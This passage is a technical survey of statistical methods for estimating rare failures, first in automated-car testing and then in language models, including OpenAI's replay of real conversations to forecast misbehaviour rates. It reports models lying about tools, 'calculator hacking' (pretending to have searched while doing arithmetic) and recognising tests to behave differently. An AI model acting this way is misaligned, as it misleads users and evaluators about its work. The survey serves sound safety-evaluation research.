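The simplest method is to divide all possible situations into separate groups, called strata, test each group on its own, and add up the results:

failure rate = Σ W_h · p_h

Here W_h is the probability that a random situation in use belongs to stratum h, and p_h is the failure rate within that stratum. If testers draw n_h random cases from each stratum, the variance of the estimate is

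Σ W_h² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

The cases sampled from each stratum have to be chosen at random. If the sample from a stratum of pedestrians near buses contained only the hardest examples, the estimate of p_h would be too high.

Suppose one scenario in 10,000 involves a pedestrian half hidden by a bus, and the car fails in 10 per cent of those scenarios. They contribute 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure rate. A tester runs 100,000 tests, 1,000 of them on these rare scenarios and 99,000 on everything else. The 1,000 tests should produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate in these scenarios with a typical error of about one percentage point. A random sample would need about 11 million scenarios to estimate their contribution to the overall rate equally well.

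The frequency of half-hidden pedestrians, 10⁻⁴, has to come from naturalistic sampling, because the 1,000 tests do not measure it. Any error in this frequency changes the estimated risk by the same proportion, so if these pedestrians are really twice as common, they contribute twice as much risk. Measuring their frequency with a typical error of 10 per cent takes about 100 occurrences, or about a million naturalistic scenarios. These cost less than a million tests because they can be recorded from cars with human drivers.

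The common stratum is a bigger problem. Even if all 99,000 tests there succeed, the zero-failure bound allows a failure rate of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the rare stratum's whole contribution. Betschinske and colleagues describe how to combine confidence levels for separate estimates: two bounds that each have 97.5 per cent confidence hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence. On that basis, the overall failure rate is below about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, if the 10⁻⁴ figure is exact. A plain random sample of 100,000 scenarios gives a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if it contains one failure, which is about the number expected if only the rare stratum causes failures. The targeted tests therefore provide much information about half-hidden pedestrians but do not tighten the bound on the overall failure rate.

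Testers can avoid this problem if they find a condition that the failure requires. For example, a detector cannot miss a pedestrian on an empty street, so empty streets need no tests. Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 allows testers to calculate the failure rate as the frequency of a triggering condition multiplied by the probability of failure once it occurs. For a car that brakes for no reason, the condition could be the software falsely predicting a collision. If false predictions are much more common than false braking, testers can measure their frequency with less driving. They also need to know how often a false prediction leads to braking, and they may get this wrong if they estimate it from an older system's recordings.

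#### Allocating tests among strata

If testers divided 100,000 tests in proportion to real frequencies, the rare stratum would get only ten. The variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to

W_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h))

which statisticians call Neyman allocation. If the common stratum has one failure per million scenarios, this rule gives the rare stratum about 2,900 tests. The typical error is then about 30 per cent of the overall failure rate, compared with 95 per cent for a random sample of the same size. If the common stratum has one failure per 100 million scenarios, the rare stratum should get about 23,000 tests.

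To apply the rule, testers need the failure rates they are trying to measure. They can estimate these from a small pilot, but it will probably find no failures in the common stratum. If they then followed the rule literally, they would run no further tests in that stratum, even though most of the uncertainty lies there. A safer plan sets a minimum number of tests for every stratum, based on the bound the developer needs.

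### Mile-based and scenario-based testing

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao and colleagues use the stratified sum to connect two ways of testing automated cars. They measure safety by the probability that a car fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. Their strata are logical scenarios, which give ranges of values, such as "a car cuts in 5 to 50 metres ahead", while a concrete scenario fixes every value. Mile-based testing amounts to drawing concrete scenarios at random, whereas scenario-based testing deliberately runs some from every logical scenario.

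Even after running tests in every logical scenario, testers need to know how often each scenario occurs in use and how often the system fails in it to estimate how much risk remains. The scenario frequencies can change, for instance when a city builds new roads.

Zhao and colleagues also ask which kind of testing makes a car safer if developers repair the faults they find. In their simplest model, the car has one fault, which causes a failure in a random scenario with probability q, and a repair removes it completely. After t random scenarios, the expected failure probability is

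q(1 − q)ᵗ

and after scenario-based testing it is

q · Π(1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

where tᵢ is the number of tests in logical scenario i and dᵢ is the chance that one of them reveals the fault.

The better method depends on where the fault is. Suppose there are 100 logical scenarios and 10,000 tests, and a scenario-based tester divides the tests equally among the scenarios. The table compares two faults, each confined to one logical scenario.

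| | Fault in a rare scenario | Fault in a common scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 0.01 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Failure rate within the scenario | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Failure probability per random scenario | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance that mile-based testing misses the fault | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Chance that scenario-based testing misses the fault | 0.003 per cent | 97 per cent |

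If scenario-based testing divides its tests equally among n logical scenarios, it is better than mile-based testing at finding a fault in a logical scenario that makes up less than 1/n of driving, and worse if the scenario makes up more. If the fault is equally likely to appear in every logical scenario, scenario-based testing is better only if its tests are more likely than random driving to reveal it.

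The number of faults found is therefore a poor measure of progress. For example, fixing one of the IBM software faults that caused a failure only once in thousands of years removes very little risk. Scenario-based testing can easily find more faults but remove less risk. The model leaves out imperfect repairs, and Zhao and colleagues call it a proof of concept, but it shows that neither method is always better. A developer with the budget for both should use both, because each tends to miss the faults that the other finds.

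### Importance sampling

Testers who run scenario-based tests often search for difficult concrete scenarios instead of drawing them at random, so one weight per stratum is not enough. Importance sampling gives every test its own weight. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in use. The tester draws n scenarios from a different distribution q(x), called the proposal, in which failures are more common, and computes

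p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · [1 if the system fails on xᵢ, otherwise 0], with w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

A scenario that the proposal generates twenty times as often as real driving counts for a twentieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average because q cancels:

Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · [1 if failure] = Σ P(x) · [1 if failure] = p

In the earlier example, the tester sampled half-hidden pedestrians 100 times as often as they occur, so the formula gives each of the 100 failures a weight of 1/100. These weights sum to 1, and dividing by the 100,000 tests gives an estimated failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

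The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [ Σ P(x)²/q(x) − p² ], summing over the scenarios in which the system fails

The sum becomes large if the proposal rarely generates a failure that is fairly probable in use. The ideal proposal would generate only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every weight would then equal p, so a single test would give p exactly. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing p, but adaptive methods try to approximate it.

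#### When the proposal misses failures

The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal distribution can generate every scenario that occurs in use and makes the system fail. If it generates only cut-ins, but half of the real failure probability comes from pedestrians, the estimate will be half the true rate. The results won't reveal the mistake, and the calculated margin of error may be small.

Giving the missing scenarios a tiny probability makes the estimate unbiased again but hardly improves it. Suppose the system always fails in a region that has a real-world probability of 10⁻⁵ but a probability of only 10⁻⁹ under the proposal. Each failure there has a weight of 10,000. A campaign of 100,000 tests will miss the region 9,999 times out of 10,000. When a campaign does hit it, one failure adds 0.1 to the estimate, which is 10,000 times the region's true contribution. The estimate is correct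 on average over many campaigns but far off in each one.

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car with automatic emergency braking driving behind another car. At each of 100 time steps, a statistical model decided whether the camera system detected the car in front. There were no crashes in 10,000 ordinary simulations. They then tried a crude proposal distribution in which the system missed the other car half the time, whatever the distance. The car with automatic braking crashed in 77 of 100 simulations, but the weighted estimate of the crash probability was only 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With 1,000 simulations, the estimate rose to 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

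A better proposal learned to produce missed detections mainly when the car was close enough for them to matter. It caused fewer crashes, 52 in 100 simulations, but its estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ was about 10³³ times higher than the crude proposal's. The crude proposal's crashes included many missed detections that had not contributed to them, which made those crashes extraordinarily improbable in ordinary driving. A proposal that produces a high share of failures is therefore not necessarily a good one.

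Even the higher figure is almost certainly far too low for a real car. The model samples each detection independently given the position and type of the vehicle ahead, so the long run of misses needed for a crash is unlikely. But a real detector that misses an object in one frame tends to miss it in the next.

#### A limit on what targeted tests can prove

A defensive mixture protects against a poorly chosen proposal distribution. Testers draw a share α of their scenarios from the proposal, which targets suspected failures, and the rest from the operational profile, so no importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture to derive an upper bound on the failure probability that is valid for a finite number of tests.

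One test of the method used a simulated drone that has to stay within a range of heights, with α set to 0.15. After a million simulations, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary sampling, and the true probability was about 0.0137. The learned map of the failure region had missed some failures, but the ordinary draws could still include them. In a simpler test with two cars, the bound also approached the true value faster than the bound from ordinary sampling did.

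Failures in these tests were not very rare, at roughly one in 100, and the advantage cannot extend to arbitrarily rare ones. If the targeted distribution misses a kind of failure, only the (1 − α)n ordinary draws can reveal it. If none of them does, the probability of that kind of failure could still be as high as 3/((1 − α)n) with 95 per cent confidence. No formula can give a smaller upper bound unless testers have another reason to believe that the targeted distribution covers all the failures. At the same confidence level, Dietrich and colleagues' bound cannot fall below about 8.6/((1 − α)n), nearly three times as high. The same difficulty arose in the common stratum, where 99,000 clean tests left a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

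### Learning a proposal from simulated traffic

Early studies of importance sampling for automated cars varied only a couple of quantities, such as the speed and distance of one other car. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to about 500 quantities. They simulated six cars on two kilometres of motorway in California. The system being tested drove one car, and neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other five.

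They found a proposal by the cross-entropy method:

1. Simulate thousands of scenes, starting with the model of ordinary traffic.
2. Rank them by danger, here the shortest time to collision.
3. Adjust the proposal to make scenes like the most dangerous 1 per cent more likely, using weights to favour those that are more probable in ordinary traffic.
4. Repeat, then estimate the probability of a dangerous event with the best proposal found.

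In simulations drawn from the learned proposal distribution, other cars boxed in the test car, and the cars behind it drove about 20 per cent faster. These simulations produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, depending on the driving system and the definition of danger. For an event with a probability of about 10 per million, the standard error after 100,000 simulations fell from 14 to 9 per million.

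The comparison leaves out the 500,000 simulations used to learn the proposal in that experiment, five times as many as the final estimate used. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 simulations for ordinary sampling, the standard error would have been about 6 per million. For a second driving system, which used camera images, they learned the proposal with only 20,000 simulations, so the reduction in simulations was more convincing.

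The proposal may also have undersampled some dangerous scenes. Under a milder definition of danger, the weighted estimate was 0.00108, about 2.5 standard errors below the 0.00133 from 1.3 million ordinary simulations. The proposal had been trained for the most extreme events, and milder ones may have happened in other ways.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches rare failures through a series of less rare events. It needs a score that shows how close each simulation came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian. The procedure is as follows:

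1. Run N simulations drawn from the operational profile and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that the most dangerous 10 per cent of them reach.
3. Discard the others and replace them with copies of those that reached the level.
4. Change each copy slightly, for example by making the pedestrian start a little earlier, and run it again. Accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the simulations distributed as they would be in use, among those beyond the level.
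5. Set a stricter level in the same way and repeat until at least 10 per cent of the simulations end in failure.
6. Multiply the fractions from all the steps.

The method is adaptive because the results determine the levels. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes six steps, since 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 simulations at a time and ten reruns of every copy, the total is about 51,000 simulations. If the reruns make the copies practically independent, the typical error is about 23 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million simulations for the same precision.

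Splitting depends on the score showing when a simulation is close to failure. A car that comes within a metre of a pedestrian may be one small change away from a collision. But if a detector fails only on one unusual coat, simulations close to that failure may all score as safe, and the early steps may discard the ones that would have led to it. Innes and Ramamoorthy also consider the reruns impractical for slow simulators.

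*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly et al., 2020) introduces a related method that replaces the strict levels with a gradually increasing preference for dangerous simulations. The method also calculates which changes would make a simulation more dangerous. It uses a neural network to reshape the space of scenarios so that successive steps overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate.

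Each method had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations, and the tests were repeated ten times. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the true failure probability, calculated from the published squared errors. The figures for the racing controllers include only random variation, because even the reference values were uncertain.

| System | Failure probability | Ordinary sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
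|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49 | 74 | 31 |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105 | 18 | 10 |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29 | 12 | 9 |
| Racing controller A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104 | 101 | 48 |
| Racing controller B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98 | 90 | 35 |

Multilevel splitting worked well for the rockets but was worse than ordinary sampling for the car on the hill. Other researchers had proved that the car's controller would succeed from any starting position in a given range, provided the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and the controller occasionally failed. The failures formed a thin, irregular region in which small changes to a simulation seldom led to other failures.

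Failure rates are worth measuring separately from average performance. The two racing controllers had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but controller A was about two and a half times as likely to perform disastrously.

Researchers can also use near misses to estimate collision rates without a simulator. Betschinske and colleagues review studies that fit a statistical distribution to the closest encounters in real driving and extrapolate to collisions. This method, called extreme value analysis, needs much less driving than waiting for collisions, but the estimate depends heavily on how researchers measure closeness. It also assumes that collisions continue the pattern of near misses, which may not hold when a detector misses a pedestrian completely.

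### Virtual traffic for a real car

The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios P/q for every manoeuvre by every other vehicle. If the proposal alters thousands of manoeuvres, these products vary enormously and a few drives dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, therefore let the surrounding traffic behave naturally almost all the time. At critical moments, one vehicle may make a hostile move, such as cutting in sharply. Unaltered manoeuvres don't change the weight because their ratio is 1.

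A neural network learned what probability to assign to the hostile move, and its reward increased as the variance of the final estimate fell. It trained only on critical moments, so in the simplest experiment it skipped 99.8 per cent of the time steps.

That experiment simulated 400 metres of driving on a two-lane motorway. The hostile traffic raised the crash probability from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test, a factor of about 20,000. The number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent fell from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of only about 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. For trips of 25 kilometres, the number of tests needed fell from 1.7 million to 1,800.

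Feng and colleagues compared the weighted crash rate with the result of 234 million simulations in natural traffic. At the stated rate, these would have contained about 37 crashes, so the comparison can confirm the total to within roughly a third, with 95 per cent confidence, but is a much weaker check on individual types of crash. In another version, the network trained on traffic generated by its own latest proposal. The weighted estimate was too low, even though the share of crashes rose steadily during training, which looked like success.

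They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, instead of an estimated 25 million and 21 million. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* put the reduction in test miles at 99.99 per cent. Nobody can run the millions of tests needed to check the result directly. The tests covered only road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not weather, and virtual cars cannot show how well sensors detect real ones.

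By 2026, researchers in this line of work were testing whole drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes the Driving Intelligence Test, in which a car drives repeated laps among simulated traffic that mixes natural and hostile behaviour. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver, who has about three crashes per million miles. Autoware therefore crashed roughly once every 330 miles. The researchers designed the traffic without using knowledge of the car's software, and they say that continuous laps revealed unsafe events that would have been hard to detect in separate short scenarios.

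The crash rate of such a poor driver is easy to measure. Ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling is hardly necessary. It would be far more useful for a car that is as safe as a human driver, but it would also be harder to check.

### How simulation fidelity enters the claim

Weights can correct for the difference between the proposal and P(x), but in a simulation P(x) is only a model of real traffic. If the model makes sudden cut-ins ten times too rare, even a correctly weighted estimate of the resulting crashes will be about ten times too low. Sinha and colleagues assume that P(x) is known and acknowledge that a gap between the model and reality could lead to overconfidence.

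Recordings of ordinary driving contain few dangerous events, so the Driving Intelligence Test's simulated traffic could behave realistically most of the time and still have the wrong crash rate. The test therefore adjusts the probability of each kind of human error until the simulated frequencies of different crash types match crash statistics. The calculation assumes that the crashes an error causes rise in proportion to its probability, which is true only for small changes, so the test repeats the adjustment in steps. This calibration corrects how often simulated human drivers crash with each other, but an automated car may provoke different errors.

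Zhao and colleagues propose a way to compare a simulator with the road. They split the difference between the simulated and the real estimate of a failure rate into three parts:

simulated estimate − real estimate = (sampling error in simulation) + (simulator bias) + (sampling error on the road)

Running more tests reduces the sampling errors but not the bias, which only a better simulator can reduce. The simulator passes if, at a chosen confidence level, the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

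In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The simulator passes if there is at least 95 per cent confidence that the two underlying rates differ by no more than two percentage points. Confidence is 83 per cent at first and 91 per cent after 4,000 simulations. After engineers improve the simulator, 2,000 new simulations produce 58 near misses and it passes. Zhao and colleagues then run 50,000 simulations and obtain a near-miss rate of 2.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 3.0.

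This narrow interval describes the failure rate in the simulator. If the real rate may differ from the simulated rate by up to two percentage points, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 5 per cent. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval from about 1.8 to 5 per cent, so the 50,000 simulations do not make the estimate of the real rate more precise. The simulations can still help engineers find failures or compare two software versions.

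The comparison is even less informative when failures are rare. If the real failure rate is 10⁻⁵, a sample of 500 road scenarios will almost always contain no failures. A simulator in which the car never fails would pass, and so would one in which it fails 100 times too often. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat failing the comparison as good evidence of a problem, but they don't consider passing it enough to show that the simulator is accurate. Developers also need evidence that its physical models are appropriate and its software is well made. Omitting a real hazard from the simulator is also worse than including a failure that could never happen on the road, because the omission can kill somebody, whereas the impossible failure wastes some engineering time.

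Innes and Ramamoorthy tried to avoid needing realistic images. They ran an object detector on real photographs and trained a small network to predict its misses from 14 variables, such as the object's type, position and how much of it was hidden. The simulator has to supply only those variables. Given one detected object and one missed object, the network ranked them correctly about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The variables therefore explain only part of the detector's behaviour. They leave out weather and time of day, and the network cannot represent false detections.

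*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a plain-language account of Dietrich and colleagues' method by the assurance company DNV, lists the assumptions behind the method's bound: that the simulator or test setup reflects the real system well enough, that the assumed operating distribution is appropriate, and that the statistical conditions hold. DNV argues that a conditional claim is still useful if others can examine and challenge the conditions. That is reasonable, but the claim should include the uncertainty about the simulator as well as the number of simulations.

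Testers could avoid simulation by applying importance sampling to real driving. They would choose routes with more hazards than usual and weight the results by how common such routes are in ordinary use. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done this. A route's weight would be hard to calculate because many of its characteristics could affect a car. Many past failures on a route might also have had causes unrelated to it. The safest way to reduce testing that the researchers identify is to leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off.

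## Rare failures of language models

Testers of automated cars need a model of real traffic to weight a simulated drive, and that model may be wrong. With a language model, part of the distribution is known exactly, because the system under test calculates it. Given a prompt, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the reply is complete. If a tester sends the same prompt a thousand times without changing the model or its settings, the thousand replies are i.i.d. by construction, and the only difficulty is that failures may be rare.

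No such procedure generates the prompts that people will send. Prompts can include long documents and earlier turns of a conversation, so they vary at least as much as street scenes. They change with the news and with each new product feature, and several in a row may come from the same person. Users also react to the model, for example by rewording a request that it has refused. The failure rate depends on both distributions:

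failure rate = Σ P(prompt) · P(failure | prompt)

A test can easily miss a failure that will occur many times in use. If a model fails once in ten million queries, a test of 100,000 random queries has a 99 per cent chance of containing no failures, but a billion queries in use should produce about 100. By the zero-failure bound, a test of that size with no failures shows only that the rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 30,000 failures per billion queries. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day.

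The same failure rate can arise in different ways. One model might have a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in ten million and never on the rest. A tester could measure the first model's failure rate by studying its replies to a single prompt, but would need about 30 million random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one on which the second model fails.

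Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. The share of unsafe replies was 7.50 per cent with five replies per prompt and 7.54 per cent with 150, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. Replies to the same prompt are correlated, so extra replies add little to an estimate of the overall rate, but they help identify which prompts can cause a failure.

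Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability for each of 309 harmful requests and for 25 ordinary rewordings of each. For one request, the estimate for the model Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk when other people word the same request differently.

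### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt can be risky even if it has not yet caused a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They work with a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a reply to that query shows the behaviour of interest. The method has five steps:

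1. Draw m evaluation queries from the same distribution as the queries in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores. Among 1,000 queries, the tenth highest score is roughly the level that one query in 100 exceeds, and the highest is roughly the level that one in 1,000 exceeds.
4. Fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where 1/n is the share of queries that score above ψ.
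5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the scores lead to the Gumbel form, for which the line in step 4 is approximately straight at high scores. They make this assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then check it against data.

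Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.005 per cent, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.09 per cent. For these probabilities p, −log p is about 10 and 7. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here 0.7. The forecast for the riskiest query is 0.7 per cent among 10,000 queries, 3 per cent among 100,000 and 44 per cent among a billion. Any such line approaches 100 per cent as the number of queries grows, which implies that a large enough deployment will include a query that almost always elicits the behaviour, but a test of 1,000 queries cannot confirm or rule this out.

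Jones and colleagues use the fitted tail to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each of the n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is fairly safe. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, a million independent queries have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

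#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four models from Anthropic's Claude family. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would reply with one fixed sentence, which they could calculate directly from its token probabilities. This measure leaves out harmful replies worded differently.

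The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the evaluation queries. If the 72 per cent and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and these were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method.

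The forecasts of aggregate risk extended to 500,000 queries and were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether the worst-query risk would exceed 50 per cent.

These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such volumes with "only slightly more extrapolation", but a tail that stays straight over three orders of magnitude can still bend over the next three.

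#### When deployment prompts differ

The forecast assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. Suppose that a feature launched after the evaluation accounts for one in 10,000 deployment queries, and that the model fails on 10 per cent of them. The evaluation would contain none of these queries, but a billion deployment queries would include 100,000 of them and produce 10,000 failures that the forecast leaves out.

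An evaluation drawn from the right distribution would probably miss these queries too. A thousand random queries have a 90 per cent chance of including none of this kind. The ten highest scores, and the line fitted to them, would then come entirely from other queries. The extrapolation works only if the riskiest queries in use continue the pattern of the riskiest ones in the test. Estimates of collision rates from near misses rely on the same assumption. The main test was a favourable case because one instruction generated all the queries about a given substance. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing evaluation queries from past usage or a small beta test, and acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

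### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has used past traffic to forecast a new model's failure rates without extrapolating. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and have the new model write the next reply. A second model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the observed rates with the forecast.

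This is naturalistic sampling of prompts from the previous model's users. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may therefore not hold for those uses.

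#### How well the forecasts matched

Williams and colleagues finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the measured rates. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
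| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts of misbehaviour rates for three models, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured rates on a logarithmic scale. Part of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because kinds of misbehaviour that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know in advance which categories those will be.

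When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had caused failures before. This set focuses on the tail without weighting its prompts, and its scores can fail to reflect failure rates in use. For instance, none of the models failed on its extremism prompts, but the measured rate of extremist content in use rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

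The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas reusing the GPT-5.2 rate would have given a figure only about three times too low. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. They concluded that the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the change in prompts alone would have produced errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

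Prompts still changed enough to affect failure rates. For the median category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations. They found only a small error from changing prompts across a series of fairly similar chat models, and they warn that it may not stay small after a major change in what a model can do.

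The same grader produced both the forecasts and the measured rates, so a close match between them does not show that the grader is accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000, it would add 5 false cases per 100,000 replies, more than the measured rate of extremist content.

Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Real prompts also avoid this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and almost all examples from conventional evaluations.

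#### Where the simulation loses resolution

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations, about the number sampled from GPT-5.2, would contain one example on average.

Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search will notice any new kind that appears at least ten times. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, a misbehaviour must occur in about 2.9 of every 100,000 to have a 99.5 per cent chance of appearing at least ten times. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's conversations. A retrospective test showed that it would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

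#### Who has the prompts

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot use such data, because real conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The simulation with WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time, a little better than chance. Outsiders can therefore get rough estimates of fairly common failures, at least for chat. WildChat's conversations came from users of earlier ChatGPT models, so they may represent other companies' users less well.

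### What the 2026 estimators sample

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could reach rarer failures by oversampling risky cases and correcting for the oversampling. Several methods from 2026 already do this for language models, but they do not all estimate the same quantity. Angell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues sample replies to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) vary the prompt.

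| Method | What it samples | Who or what supplies the reference distribution | Probabilities reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues: importance sampling | Replies to one prompt | The tested model | About 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples |
| Liu and colleagues: weighted ensemble | Replies to one prompt | The tested model | About 10⁻⁵ on a small story-writing model; 10⁻² to 10⁻³ on larger models |
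| Parulekar and Liu: activation-space splitting | Internal states produced by prompts | Researchers, who specify the prompts | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ on models with one to four layers |
| Eshra and colleagues: RARETRAP | Artificial prompts | A second language model | About 10⁻⁴ on commercial models |

#### Replies to a fixed prompt

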